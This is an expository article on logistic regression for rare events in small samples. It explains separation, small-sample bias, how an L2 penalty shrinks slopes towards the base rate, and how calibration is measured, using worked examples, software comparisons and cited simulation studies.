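# Logistic Regression for Rare Events in Small Samples: Shrinkage, Extreme Probabilities and Firth's Correction

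## What are logistic regression, shrinkage and calibration?

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event from measured features. Doctors use it to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and political scientists have used it to study which pairs of countries go to war. The usual way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. This works well when the sample is large and both outcomes are common. When the sample is small or one outcome is rare, maximum likelihood tends to give coefficients that are too far from zero and predictions that carry over poorly to new data (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021, *To tune or not to tune*).

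The standard response is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated coefficients towards a fixed value, usually zero. This makes them vary less from sample to sample but introduces some bias. Whether the resulting probabilities should be believed depends on their calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency with which the event happens.

### From a weighted sum to a probability

If an event has probability π, its odds are π/(1 − π). A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. It is zero at even odds, negative for anything less likely than not, and has no lower or upper limit, so a weighted sum of features can stand for it directly:

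η = log(π/(1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

Here η is the linear predictor. The intercept β₀ is the logit for a case whose features are all zero, and the other coefficients are slopes. Raising x₁ by one unit adds β₁ to the logit, which multiplies the odds by e^(β₁). Solving for π gives the S-shaped logistic curve, π = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

| Logit | Odds | Probability | Steepness of the curve, π(1 − π) |
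|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 11.9% | 0.105 |
| −4.6 | 0.0101 | 1.0% | 0.0099 |
| −16 | 0.00000011 | about 1 in 8.9 million | 0.00000011 |

The last column is the change in probability per unit of logit for a small step. At −4.6 the curve is already 25 times flatter than at a logit of 0. At −16 it is so flat that the logit could move by several units with no visible effect on the probability. This is called saturation. A forecast of one in 8.9 million is still a very strong claim, and counting events in a few hundred cases could not support it.

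### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Write yᵢ = 1 if case i had the event and 0 if it did not. The log-likelihood adds up, over all cases, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

ℓ(β) = Σ [yᵢ log πᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − πᵢ)]

Substituting the logistic curve turns each term into yᵢηᵢ − log(1 + e^ηᵢ), and the derivative of that with respect to ηᵢ is simply yᵢ − πᵢ, the outcome minus the prediction. At the maximum the derivative with respect to every coefficient is zero, which gives the score equations, one for each coefficient:

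Σ (yᵢ − πᵢ) xᵢₖ = 0

The intercept is the slope of a feature that equals 1 for every case, so its equation is Σyᵢ = Σπᵢ. Dividing both sides by the number of cases shows that the mean predicted probability equals the observed event rate. This holds even if the features predict poorly, as long as the equations have a finite solution. They have none under separation, when some combination of features divides the events from the non-events.

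Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth’s logistic regression with rare events*, give a table in which 5 of 100 people without a risk factor have the event, as does 1 of 5 people with it. The probabilities fitted by maximum likelihood equal these observed proportions, 5% and 20%. The intercept is log(5/95) = −2.94 and the slope is 1.56, an odds ratio of 4.75. The predictions add up to 100 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.20 = 6 events, the number observed, and their mean is 5.71%.

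### How much information is in the sample

The same table shows how little we can learn from a sample of 105. The Fisher information measures this by how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum. It equals the matrix X′WX, where X holds the features and a column of ones for the intercept, and W is a diagonal matrix whose entry for case i is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). Inverting X′WX gives the approximate variances of the estimated coefficients. Each case therefore has weight π(1 − π), which is the steepness in the table of logits above. A case with a 50% risk has a weight of 0.25 and one with a 1% risk has a weight of 0.0099, so it takes about 25 of the second kind to match one of the first.

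Each case has weight πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), so the weights sum to Σπᵢ − Σπᵢ². The intercept's score equation makes Σπᵢ equal the number of events, so the total weight cannot exceed that number. A thousand cases at 1% risk have a total weight of 9.9, about the same as forty cases at 50%. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war, so the total weight is at most 1,042.

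For the table of 105 people the variance of the slope has a simple form, the sum of one over each of the four cell counts:

1/5 + 1/95 + 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.46

The 95 people with neither the risk factor nor the event contribute 0.01 to this sum, and the single event among those with the risk factor contributes 1. Doubling the 95 to 190 would lower the variance only from 1.461 to 1.455, whereas one more event in the group with the risk factor would lower it to 0.96. With the original counts, the usual 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.4 to 51, and the formula behind it is doubtful with so few events.

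King and Zeng give a general reason why events are more informative than non-events. If the features predict anything, cases that had the event tend to have higher fitted probabilities, closer to one half, and therefore larger weights. Wang (2020) made this precise in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*. He let the event become rarer as the sample grew, with the slopes fixed and the intercept falling, and proved that the error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks like one over the square root of the number of events, rather than the number of cases as in the familiar rule. His theorem also requires the number of events to grow without limit, so it shows that events are the right thing to count but not that the approximation is accurate with only ten of them.

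To help researchers plan sample sizes, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, express the variance of the coefficients as the product of one over the sample size and the inverse of the average information per person. They also report that an older set of criteria, aimed at estimating overall risk precisely and limiting overfitting, would require at least 453 people, with 27 expected events, for a model of diabetic foot ulcers with three predictor coefficients and a base rate of 5.9%. They regard this as a minimum because estimates of individual patients' risks can remain very uncertain in a sample that meets it.

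### The L2 penalty

The L2 penalty, which statisticians also call ridge, subtracts a charge for large slopes from the log-likelihood. Šinkovec and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

ℓ(β) − (λ/2) Σ βₖ²

where the sum runs over the slopes and leaves out the intercept. A larger λ means more shrinkage, and λ = 0 gives maximum likelihood back. The score equation for each slope becomes Σ(yᵢ − πᵢ)xᵢₖ = λβₖ, so the fit now tolerates a mismatch in proportion to the size of the slope. The intercept's equation does not change, and the mean prediction still equals the event rate. (Firth's correction, a different penalty built from the Fisher information, includes the intercept and loses this property.)

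With λ = 1 and the risk factor coded 0 or 1, the slope in the table of 105 people falls from 1.56 to 0.54. The predicted risk for the small group drops from 20% to 9.2%, the risk for everyone else rises from 5% to 5.5%, and the mean stays at 5.71%.

That result depends on the units of the feature. A weight measured in grams has a slope a thousand times smaller than the same weight in kilograms, so the penalty barely shrinks it. The usual remedy is to standardise every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one. Standardising makes a large difference for a rare 0/1 feature. The risk factor in the example has a standard deviation of only 0.21, so after standardising, λ = 1 reduces the slope only to 1.46 and leaves the small group's predicted risk at 18.7%. Two analysts could both report "ridge with λ = 1" on these data and give predicted risks for the highest-risk people that differ by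 a factor of two.

The *LogisticRegression* class in scikit-learn, Python's most common machine-learning library, applies an L2 penalty by default. Its setting C, which defaults to 1, is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so λ = 1/C in the notation used here. As of December 2026, scikit-learn's development documentation lists C as deprecated from version 1.10 and due for removal in 1.14. Its replacement is alpha = 1/C, which also defaults to 1. The documentation's formula divides both the loss and the penalty by the sample size, which leaves the solution unchanged, so alpha equals λ.

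The R package glmnet divides the log-likelihood, but not the penalty, by the number of cases N, so λ here equals N times glmnet's lambda. A glmnet lambda of 0.01 therefore means λ = 1 with 100 cases and λ = 100 with 10,000.

| Software | Setting | λ in the notation used here | Default penalty | Standardises features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn to 1.9 | C | 1/C | L2, λ = 1 | no |
| scikit-learn 1.10 | alpha | alpha | L2, λ = 1 | no |
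| glmnet | lambda, with alpha = 0 | N × lambda | lasso, over a grid of lambdas | yes |

In scikit-learn, alpha sets the strength of the penalty, but in glmnet it selects the type. The glmnet default of 1 gives the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the slopes and can set some of them to exactly zero. Setting alpha = 0 gives ridge.

A second trap is that some software penalises the intercept. glmnet and scikit-learn's default solver never do, but scikit-learn's older solver, "liblinear", does. The documentation for the stable release still recommends liblinear for small datasets, although the library will drop it in version 1.12. Penalising the intercept pulls the baseline logit towards zero, which is a probability of one half. On the table of 105 people, with λ = 1, it raises the mean prediction from 5.7% to 8.1%. That is a serious error for a rare event, and many users would not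 expect the choice of solver to cause it.

### Judging the probabilities

A model can rank cases badly or give them the wrong probabilities, and these failures need different measures. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the event above cases without it. It is commonly measured by the c-statistic. Among all pairs of one case with the event and one without, this is the share in which the case with the event had the higher prediction, counting ties as half. It equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC), with 0.5 for no ability to discriminate and 1 for perfect ranking. Because the c-statistic depends only on ranks, dividing every prediction by 100 leaves it unchanged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model for ovarian tumours that has an AUROC of 0.91.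 After the division, the AUROC would be the same, but even women at extremely high risk would have predictions so low that they would be directed away from the surgery they need.

Average calibration compares the mean prediction with the event rate. With an unpenalised intercept, the two are always equal on the data used for fitting, so the comparison is informative only on other data, as *Calibration* (2019) points out. The calibration slope, which describes the spread of the predictions, is the slope from a logistic regression of new outcomes on the model's linear predictor. Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, being too low for low-risk cases and too high for high-risk ones. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

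Two further measures each summarise prediction error in a single number. The root mean squared error of the predictions is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true probability. It can be calculated only when the true probabilities are known, so it is used mostly in simulations. Log loss, which is calculated from the predictions and the observed outcomes, is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, divided by the number of cases. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists binary cross-entropy as another name for it. Before the division, an event with a predicted probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, one with a predicted probability of 0.1% adds 6.9, and one with a predicted logit of −16 adds 16.

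Suppose 1,000 new patients fall into two groups. Nine of the 900 low-risk patients have the event (1%), as do 40 of the 100 high-risk patients (40%). Model A predicts exactly these risks. Model B predicts 0.1% for the low-risk group and 48.1% for the high-risk group.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction (event rate 4.9%) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| c-statistic | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.61 |
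| Root mean squared error, taking the observed shares as true | 0 | 0.027 |
| Log loss | 0.118 | 0.132 |

Model B ranks patients as well as model A does and gets the average risk right, but it understates the risk of nine patients in ten by a factor of ten. The calibration slope reveals this error. The root mean squared error mostly misses it, because predicting 0.1% instead of 1% is a tiny error in absolute terms. About 90% of the squared error comes from the high-risk group, where the prediction is off by a fifth. Log loss is more sensitive here, since the nine events in the low-risk group each add 6.9 to the total instead of 4.6. A small root mean squared error is therefore weak evidence that predicted probabilities near zero are accurate.

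Real models show similar gaps between ranking and calibration. *Calibration* cites a validation of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify under QRISK2-2011 and 206 under NICE Framingham.

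## Why do few events push fitted probabilities to zero or one?

In a sample with few events, some feature often closely matches the outcome by chance. Maximum likelihood fits that pattern with a steep slope, which gives probabilities near zero or one. The estimated slope is finite but tends to be too large when the pattern has a few exceptions in the sample. If there are none, a steeper slope always fits better, so the estimate is infinite.

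### Separation and overlap

*On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) divides samples into three types. Under complete separation, some weighted sum of the features, including an intercept, is above zero for every event and below zero for every non-event. Quasi-complete separation is the same except that the sum is exactly zero for some cases. In all other samples, the events and non-events overlap. Maximum likelihood has a finite solution only under overlap.

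The data set in UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* has four non-events, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 3, and four events, at x = 5, 6, 10 and 11. Suppose the predicted probability is one half at x = 4, so that η = β(x − 4), and let the slope β grow.

| Slope β | Log-likelihood | Probability at x = 3 | Probability at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.55 | 50% | 50% |
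| 1 | −1.25 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | −0.42 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 5 | −0.020 | 0.67% | 99.33% |
| 10 | −0.00014 | 0.0045% | 99.9955% |

As β increases, the log-likelihood keeps rising towards its upper limit of zero without reaching it. Its derivative with respect to β is Σ(yᵢ − πᵢ)(xᵢ − 4). Both factors are positive for an event and negative for a non-event, so every term is positive at any finite slope, and the score equation, which sets the sum to zero, has no solution. Eight cases are too few to distinguish a risk of 0.67% from one of 0.0045%, but the more extreme value always has the higher likelihood.

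UCLA's second data set has ten cases, with non-events at 1, 2, 3 and 3 and events at 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11. At x = 3 there are two non-events and one event. The fitted probability there can stay at one third while the probabilities below and above x = 3 go to zero and one, respectively. The log-likelihood then rises towards 2 log(2/3) + log(1/3) = −1.91 instead of zero. According to the documentation of SAS, a commercial statistics package, this pattern, called quasi-complete separation, is unlikely when the features are truly continuous, because it needs ties.

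Fitted probabilities most often reach zero or one because a two-by-two table has an empty cell. In the table of 105 people used earlier, one of the five people with the risk factor had the event. If that person had not had it, the fitted risk for the group would have been zero and the slope minus infinity. If the true risk is 20%, a group of five has no events in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of samples. A larger group helps less when the event is rare. A group of 50 people with a true risk of 1% still has a 61% chance of having no events.

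*Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) lists small samples, unbalanced outcomes, rare exposures and strong associations as causes of separation. Separation can also occur in large samples. In a study of 4,132 colonoscopies, the procedure succeeded for every patient who had used the least used of four bowel purgatives. By the time the study had 5,000 patients, the procedure had failed for one user of that purgative. In another study, none of 17 seed-eating birds had intestinal parasites, so the fitted probability for such birds was zero. After the investigators collected more birds, 2 of 30 had parasites.

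Collecting more data until the separation disappears can be expensive. In simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, doing so required samples that were on average up to 11.8 times as large as the original.

### What the software reports

Fitting software takes a finite number of steps, so it usually reports a finite estimate even when the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. For example, Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season played before 3 December 2014. This model is a logistic regression in which the logit of the probability that one team beats another is the difference between their abilities. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, and the San Antonio Spurs, whose ability was set to zero, had won 13 of 17.

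The maximum likelihood estimate for the 76ers is minus infinity. The standard fitting function in the statistics language R, glm, returned −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning. A Wald test divides an estimate by its standard error and compares the ratio with a normal distribution. Here the ratio is −0.02 and the p-value is about 0.98, which would normally mean no evidence of a difference between the two teams. But Fisher's exact test on the two teams' records, which ignores whom they played, gives a p-value of about 5 in a million.

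The way the software searches for the maximum explains both the estimate and its standard error. At each step it changes the coefficients by the derivative of the log-likelihood divided by the information. For a group of m cases with no events, a coefficient of its own and a current fitted probability of π, the derivative is −mπ and the information is mπ(1 − π), so the step is −1/(1 − π), or about −1 once π is small. The coefficient therefore falls by about one unit per step until the fit improves too little for the software to continue. Each step also divides the information by about e, which multiplies the standard error by about 1.65. The Wald ratio tends to zero because the standard error grows exponentially while the size of the estimate grows only linearly.

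Two other data sets show the same pattern. *Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020) models Republican support in a 1964 election poll in which none of the 87 Black respondents preferred the Republican candidate. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) uses a survey about trips to a Texas lake, in which everyone who had paid the annual fee had also made a trip.

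| Data | Coefficient from R | Standard error | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76ers, 0 wins in 17 games | −19.24 | 844.97 | −0.02 |
| 1964 poll, 0 supporters among 87 | −16.83 | 420.40 | −0.04 |
| Lake survey, all fee-payers made a trip | 15.98 | 602.91 | 0.03 |

The lake fit took 15 steps to reach 15.98, in line with one unit per step. Gelman and colleagues call such estimates essentially meaningless because they depend on when the procedure stops. Programs stop at different points, so when UCLA fitted the eight cases above with a second feature added, it got a slope for x of 4.49 from SAS and 15.29 from R. Rusch and colleagues worry that an analyst who sees a p-value of 0.98 will drop the variable, even though it is a near-perfect predictor in the lake survey.

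R warns about fitted probabilities that are "numerically 0 or 1" only when one comes within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of zero or one. That is a logit of about ±34, and none of the three coefficients in the table is close to that size. SAS checks for fitted probabilities above fixed cut-offs after its eighth step. Stata reports the feature responsible, then by default drops both that feature and the cases it predicts perfectly. In UCLA's second data set, this leaves three of the ten cases. It is more reliable to search directly for a separating combination by linear programming, as the R package detectseparation does.

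Checking for separation matters in small trials. In the simulations of *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026), models rarely failed to converge. But in some settings with 30 or 60 patients and strongly predictive features, more than 30% of samples had separation even though the model appeared to converge normally. This did not occur with more than 90 patients.

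### Finite estimates that are too large

Even when overlap makes the estimate finite, it can be inaccurate. Suppose the true risk is 5% and the sample has 100 observations. Five events give a logit of −2.94. Three events give −3.48, which is 0.53 too low, and seven give −2.59, which is 0.36 too high. Because missing events shift the logit more than extra events do, the estimate is too low on average. Estimated slopes are similarly skewed, with a long tail toward stronger effects and separated samples at its extreme, where the estimates are infinite.

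For the intercept, King and Zeng derived an approximation to this bias. With n cases and an event share of ȳ, it is

(ȳ − 0.5) / (n ȳ(1 − ȳ))

When events are rare, the bias is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. Ten events in 1,000 cases give a bias of −0.05, which turns a risk of 1% into 0.95%. As with the variance of the coefficients, the number of events matters much more than their share. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, but not 2,000 in 100,000. Under the formula, the bias is −0.024 in the first example and −0.0002 in the second.

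King and Zeng conclude that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, even with thousands of cases. This cannot be true of every prediction, because the mean prediction equals the observed event rate, which is right on average over repeated samples. If predictions for low-risk cases are too low, those for some higher-risk cases must be too high.

van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, measured the bias of the slopes in 465 simulated scenarios with 10,000 data sets each. In the first part of the study they used only continuous features, so that separation almost never occurred and the bias of finite estimates could be seen on its own. The table gives the bias as a percentage of the true slope.

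| Features in the model | Events per variable | Average bias, maximum likelihood | Largest bias, maximum likelihood | Average bias, Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–10 | 8.4% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 12–18 | 4.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20–30 | 2.9% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 15–30 | 7.8% | 18.8% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 35–50 | 3.6% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 55–150 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

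The bias is larger in the fourth row than in the second, despite more events per variable. One reason is that the fourth row includes models with a single feature, where 15 events per variable means only 15 events in total. It also includes stronger effects, which increase the bias. Adding non-events while keeping the number of events fixed reduced the bias. Events per variable is a rough guide at best, and van Smeden and colleagues considered the evidence for the popular minimum of ten weak.

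They also found a reason earlier studies of that minimum disagreed. Researchers usually throw out simulated samples with separation, which are the samples with the strongest apparent effects. In scenarios with a yes-or-no feature and six or eight events per variable, discarding them made the average bias negative. Keeping them is no better, because the reported slopes then depend on the software's stopping rule. In one scenario with four events and four non-events, where the true slope was 1.39, the average bias was 0.86 under one rule and 41.3 under another.

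Bias is also a small part of the total error. With 6 to 10 events per variable, the average bias was 0.069 and the average mean squared error was 0.169, so squared bias makes up roughly 3% of the mean squared error and variation between samples makes up the rest. When a single small study gives an extreme slope, chance is usually a bigger cause than systematic bias.

### Adding features

Every additional feature makes it easier to find a combination that separates the sample. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when separation becomes almost certain as the number of cases n and the number of normally distributed features p grow at a fixed ratio p/n. The probability that maximum likelihood has a finite solution tends to one if this ratio is below a certain threshold and to zero if it is above.

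The formula is simplest when the features are unrelated to the outcome. Let Y be 1 for an event and −1 for a non-event, and let Z be a standard normal variable independent of Y. The threshold is then the minimum, over all real t, of the mean of max(tY − Z, 0)². When events and non-events are equally common, the minimum occurs at t = 0 and the threshold is one half, as Thomas Cover had already shown. Candès and Sur give 0.255 for a 90 to 10 split, and the last two rows below come from applying their formula to lower base rates.

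| Base rate | Threshold for p/n | Features at the threshold with 1,000 cases | Events per feature at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.255 | 255 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.164 | 164 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.052 | 52 | 0.19 |

For a given sample size, imbalance lowers the number of features the sample can support. Adding non-events to a fixed number of events raises it, because they make separation slightly harder. This agrees with van Smeden and colleagues' finding about bias.

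Features that predict the outcome lower the threshold further, and it falls towards zero as their effect grows. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models for yes-or-no outcomes and to a wider family of feature distributions.

In simulations with 4,000 cases and a 90 to 10 split, Candès and Sur found a finite solution in every run with p/n below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. The transition is wider in smaller samples, with a width of roughly 1/√n. With 1,000 cases that is about 0.03, which is more than half the threshold at a 1% base rate. Rare yes-or-no features can also separate a sample at a much lower p/n than normally distributed ones, because a single empty cell is enough.

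Fitted probabilities can be inaccurate even below the threshold. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) reports a simulation with 4,000 cases, 800 features and equally common outcomes, which is 2.5 events per variable. The estimated slopes were about 1.5 times their true values. Multiplying a logit by 1.5 turns a true risk of 10% into 3.6% and a true risk of 1% into 0.1%, before any random error. In a related simulation, the estimates for features with no effect had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the usual formula gives 2.66. The classical theory assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the sample grows, so having thousands of cases does not help if the number of features grows in proportion.

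### How often fits fail when events are rare

In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, Chang (2026) simulated rare events with three independent normal features, slopes of 1, −0.7 and 0.5, and 1,000 repetitions per setting. Chang classed a fit as unstable if the sample contained only one outcome class, the software failed to converge or gave a convergence warning, the coefficient vector had a norm above 50, a logit went beyond ±30, or more than 1% of the fitted probabilities were within 0.000001 of zero or one.

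| Base rate | Cases | Mean number of events | One class only | Unstable, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9.8 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 500 | 50.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 37.9% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 500 | 5.0 | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 19.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 | 8.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 10.0 | 0% | 1.7% |

With about ten events, the rate of unstable fits was nearly the same in samples of 100 cases as in samples of 2,000. At a base rate of 1% with 100 cases, more than half of the unstable fits came from samples with only one class, which can be used to bound the overall risk but not to estimate any slope. Of the samples with both classes, 46% still gave an unstable fit. On new data, the typical fitted model in this setting did worse than a forecast of 1% for everyone, with a median log loss of 0.076 against 0.056.

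With more features, most fits were unstable. Chang used five features with real effects and added either 15 or 45 with no effect. With 1,000 cases and a 1% base rate, or about ten events, 79.9% of fits with 20 features were unstable, as were all fits with 50. The Candès–Sur threshold would allow 52 features if none had an effect. However, Chang's features included strong predictors, which lower the threshold, and the definition of instability covers more than separation.

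Real data gave similar results. Chang drew random subsamples from 20,190 records of the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, with poor health reported in 1.5% of them. One model used six features, and the other added their squares and products to make 27. Chang compared a fit with almost no penalty, to approximate maximum likelihood, with a ridge fit at λ = 1. The table gives medians of the largest absolute logits.

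| Features | Cases | Mean number of events | Unstable, almost no penalty | Largest logit, almost no penalty | Largest logit, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 3.2 | 77.0% | 23.9 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 500 | 7.4 | 29.7% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 14.9 | 3.5% | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 27 | 200 | 3.0 | 100% | 311.6 | 11.8 |
| 27 | 500 | 7.4 | 100% | 430.5 | 12.8 |
| 27 | 1,000 | 15.1 | 99.6% | 169.6 | 11.9 |

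Chang also reports log losses for these fits, calculated on the same cases used for fitting. With 27 features and 200 cases, the loss is 0.002 for the almost unpenalised fit and 0.033 for the ridge fit. The lower loss reflects how closely the model fitted the three events in the data, and is not evidence that it would predict new cases better.

The ridge penalty removed the most extreme values, but with 27 features the largest logits were still about 12. A logit of −12.8 is a probability of about 1 in 360,000, yet these samples had only seven events on average. Chang fitted the models with scikit-learn's liblinear solver, which also shrinks the intercept towards zero, so a ridge fit with an unpenalised intercept would probably have produced logits at least as extreme.

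## What does an L2 penalty do when the event is rare?

An L2 penalty pulls every slope towards zero, and the pull has more effect when the data contain less information. A sample with few events contains little, so the same λ that hardly changes a model of a common outcome can remove half the slope, or nearly all of it, when the event is rare. The predictions then cluster around the base rate.

### How the base rate sets the strength of the penalty

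Take a single feature, standardised to mean zero and standard deviation one, and let b be its maximum likelihood slope. Close to its maximum the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, and its curvature is the Fisher information I:

ℓ(β) ≈ ℓ(b) − (I/2)(β − b)²

The penalty subtracts (λ/2)β². Setting the derivative of the whole to zero gives I(b − β) = λβ, so the penalised slope is

β ≈ b × I/(I + λ)

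The information about the slope is Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)xᵢ². If the feature's effect is modest, each πᵢ is near the base rate π, and for a standardised feature Σxᵢ² equals the number of cases n. That makes I about nπ(1 − π), and the shrinkage factor becomes

nπ(1 − π) / (nπ(1 − π) + λ)

The table gives this approximate factor for 1,000 cases. A factor of 0.50 means that the penalty halves the slope.

| Base rate | nπ(1 − π) | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
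|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

For a rare event, nπ(1 − π) nearly equals the number of events, so the factor is close to events/(events + λ). A λ equal to the number of events halves the slope. Adding non-events does not weaken the penalty. With ten events and λ = 10, the factor is 0.50 whether there are 1,000 cases or 100,000. To get back to 0.96 with the same λ and a base rate of 1%, an analyst would need about 25,000 cases.

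glmnet divides the log-likelihood by the number of cases, so the shrinkage factor is π(1 − π)/(π(1 − π) + lambda), which does not depend on the sample size. With a lambda of 0.01, the factor is 0.96 at a 50% base rate and 0.50 at 1%. Collecting more data therefore does not reduce the shrinkage if lambda is fixed instead of chosen by cross-validation.

The approximation is good for a normally distributed feature. With a true slope of 1, a 1% base rate and a sample of 1,000 that matches the population exactly, the penalised slope is 0.49 at λ = 10 and 0.089 at λ = 100, compared with 0.50 and 0.090 from the formula. The approximation is worse for a rare yes-or-no feature. In the earlier table of 105 people with six events, the formula gives a factor of 0.85 at λ = 1, which would cut the slope from 1.56 to 1.32, but the actual penalised slope, after standardising, is 1.46. The formula underestimates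 the information because the five people with the risk factor have a higher risk than the base rate. Replacing nπ(1 − π), which is 5.7, with the information at the maximum likelihood estimate, which is 15.1, raises the factor to 0.94 and gives the right slope.

Heavier shrinkage with fewer events is often desirable, because the unpenalised slope is also noisier. Its variance is about 1/I. If the true slope is β and the shrinkage factor is s, the mean squared error of the shrunken slope is

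(1 − s)²β² + s²/I

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Their sum is smallest when λ = 1/β², whatever the base rate. The best λ is therefore 1 for a true slope of 1, and 10 for a true slope of about 0.32.

Choosing the wrong λ can do more harm when the event is rare. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the analyst uses λ = 10, which is ten times too large. With 1,000 cases at a 50% base rate, the mean squared error rises from 0.0040 without a penalty to 0.0052, which few people would notice. At a 1% base rate, it rises from 0.10 to 0.28. A λ that has worked well on balanced data can therefore do worse than no penalty on a rare event, even though the features have the same effects.

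### Collapse to the base rate

As the penalty strength λ grows, the slopes shrink to zero while the unpenalised intercept keeps the mean prediction equal to the event rate. In the limit, the model predicts the event rate for every case.

The next table gives approximate results for a normally distributed feature, with 1,000 cases and a base rate of 1%. The slope is calculated from the shrinkage factor, and the intercept is set so that the mean prediction stays at 1%. The unpenalised slope is 1, which is assumed to be the true slope.

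| λ | Slope | Prediction 2 SD below the mean | At the mean | 2 SD above | Calibration slope | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08% | 0.62% | 4.4% | 1.0 | 0.0512 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33% | 0.89% | 2.4% | 2.0 | 0.0524 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.83% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11 | 0.0552 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | none | 0.0560 |

In the first row, the case two standard deviations above the mean has about 50 times the risk of the case two standard deviations below it. The ratio falls to 7 with λ = 10 and to 1.4 with λ = 100. At a 50% base rate, a penalty of λ = 10 on the same feature would lower the prediction for the case above the mean only from 88% to 87%.

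With λ = 100, about 95% of all cases get a forecast between 0.83% and 1.2%, so a forecast of 1.2% is low because the event is rare and gives almost no information about the individual case. The true risk here is 4.4%, nearly four times the forecast, and a reader may wrongly take the low number as evidence that the case is safe. Maximum likelihood can produce equally low forecasts for the opposite reason, because the estimated slope is too steep. The two are easy to tell apart once the base rate is known, since a forecast shrunk by the penalty is close to the base rate and an overconfident one is far below it.

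Of the usual measures, the calibration slope shows the collapse most clearly, though estimating it precisely takes many events. Average calibration is perfect in every row, and the c-statistic is about 0.76 in the first three rows because shrinking a single slope leaves the ranking unchanged. Log loss gets worse, but only slightly, since even the true model beats a constant forecast of 1% by only about 9%. With a few dozen events in a validation sample, chance could easily hide the difference between log losses of 0.0512 and 0.0524.

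### A calibration guarantee and its conditions

Given these results, it may seem odd that an L2 penalty comes with a proof of good calibration. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, give the first such proof for models fitted to a finite sample in the standard way. Their measure, the smooth calibration error, is the largest possible value of

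E[h(f)(Y − f)]

where f is the predicted probability, Y is the outcome and h is any function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than f itself. The function h selects which predictions to check. If a model predicts too low whenever it predicts about 30%, some h that is large near 0.3 will expose it. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero for every h.

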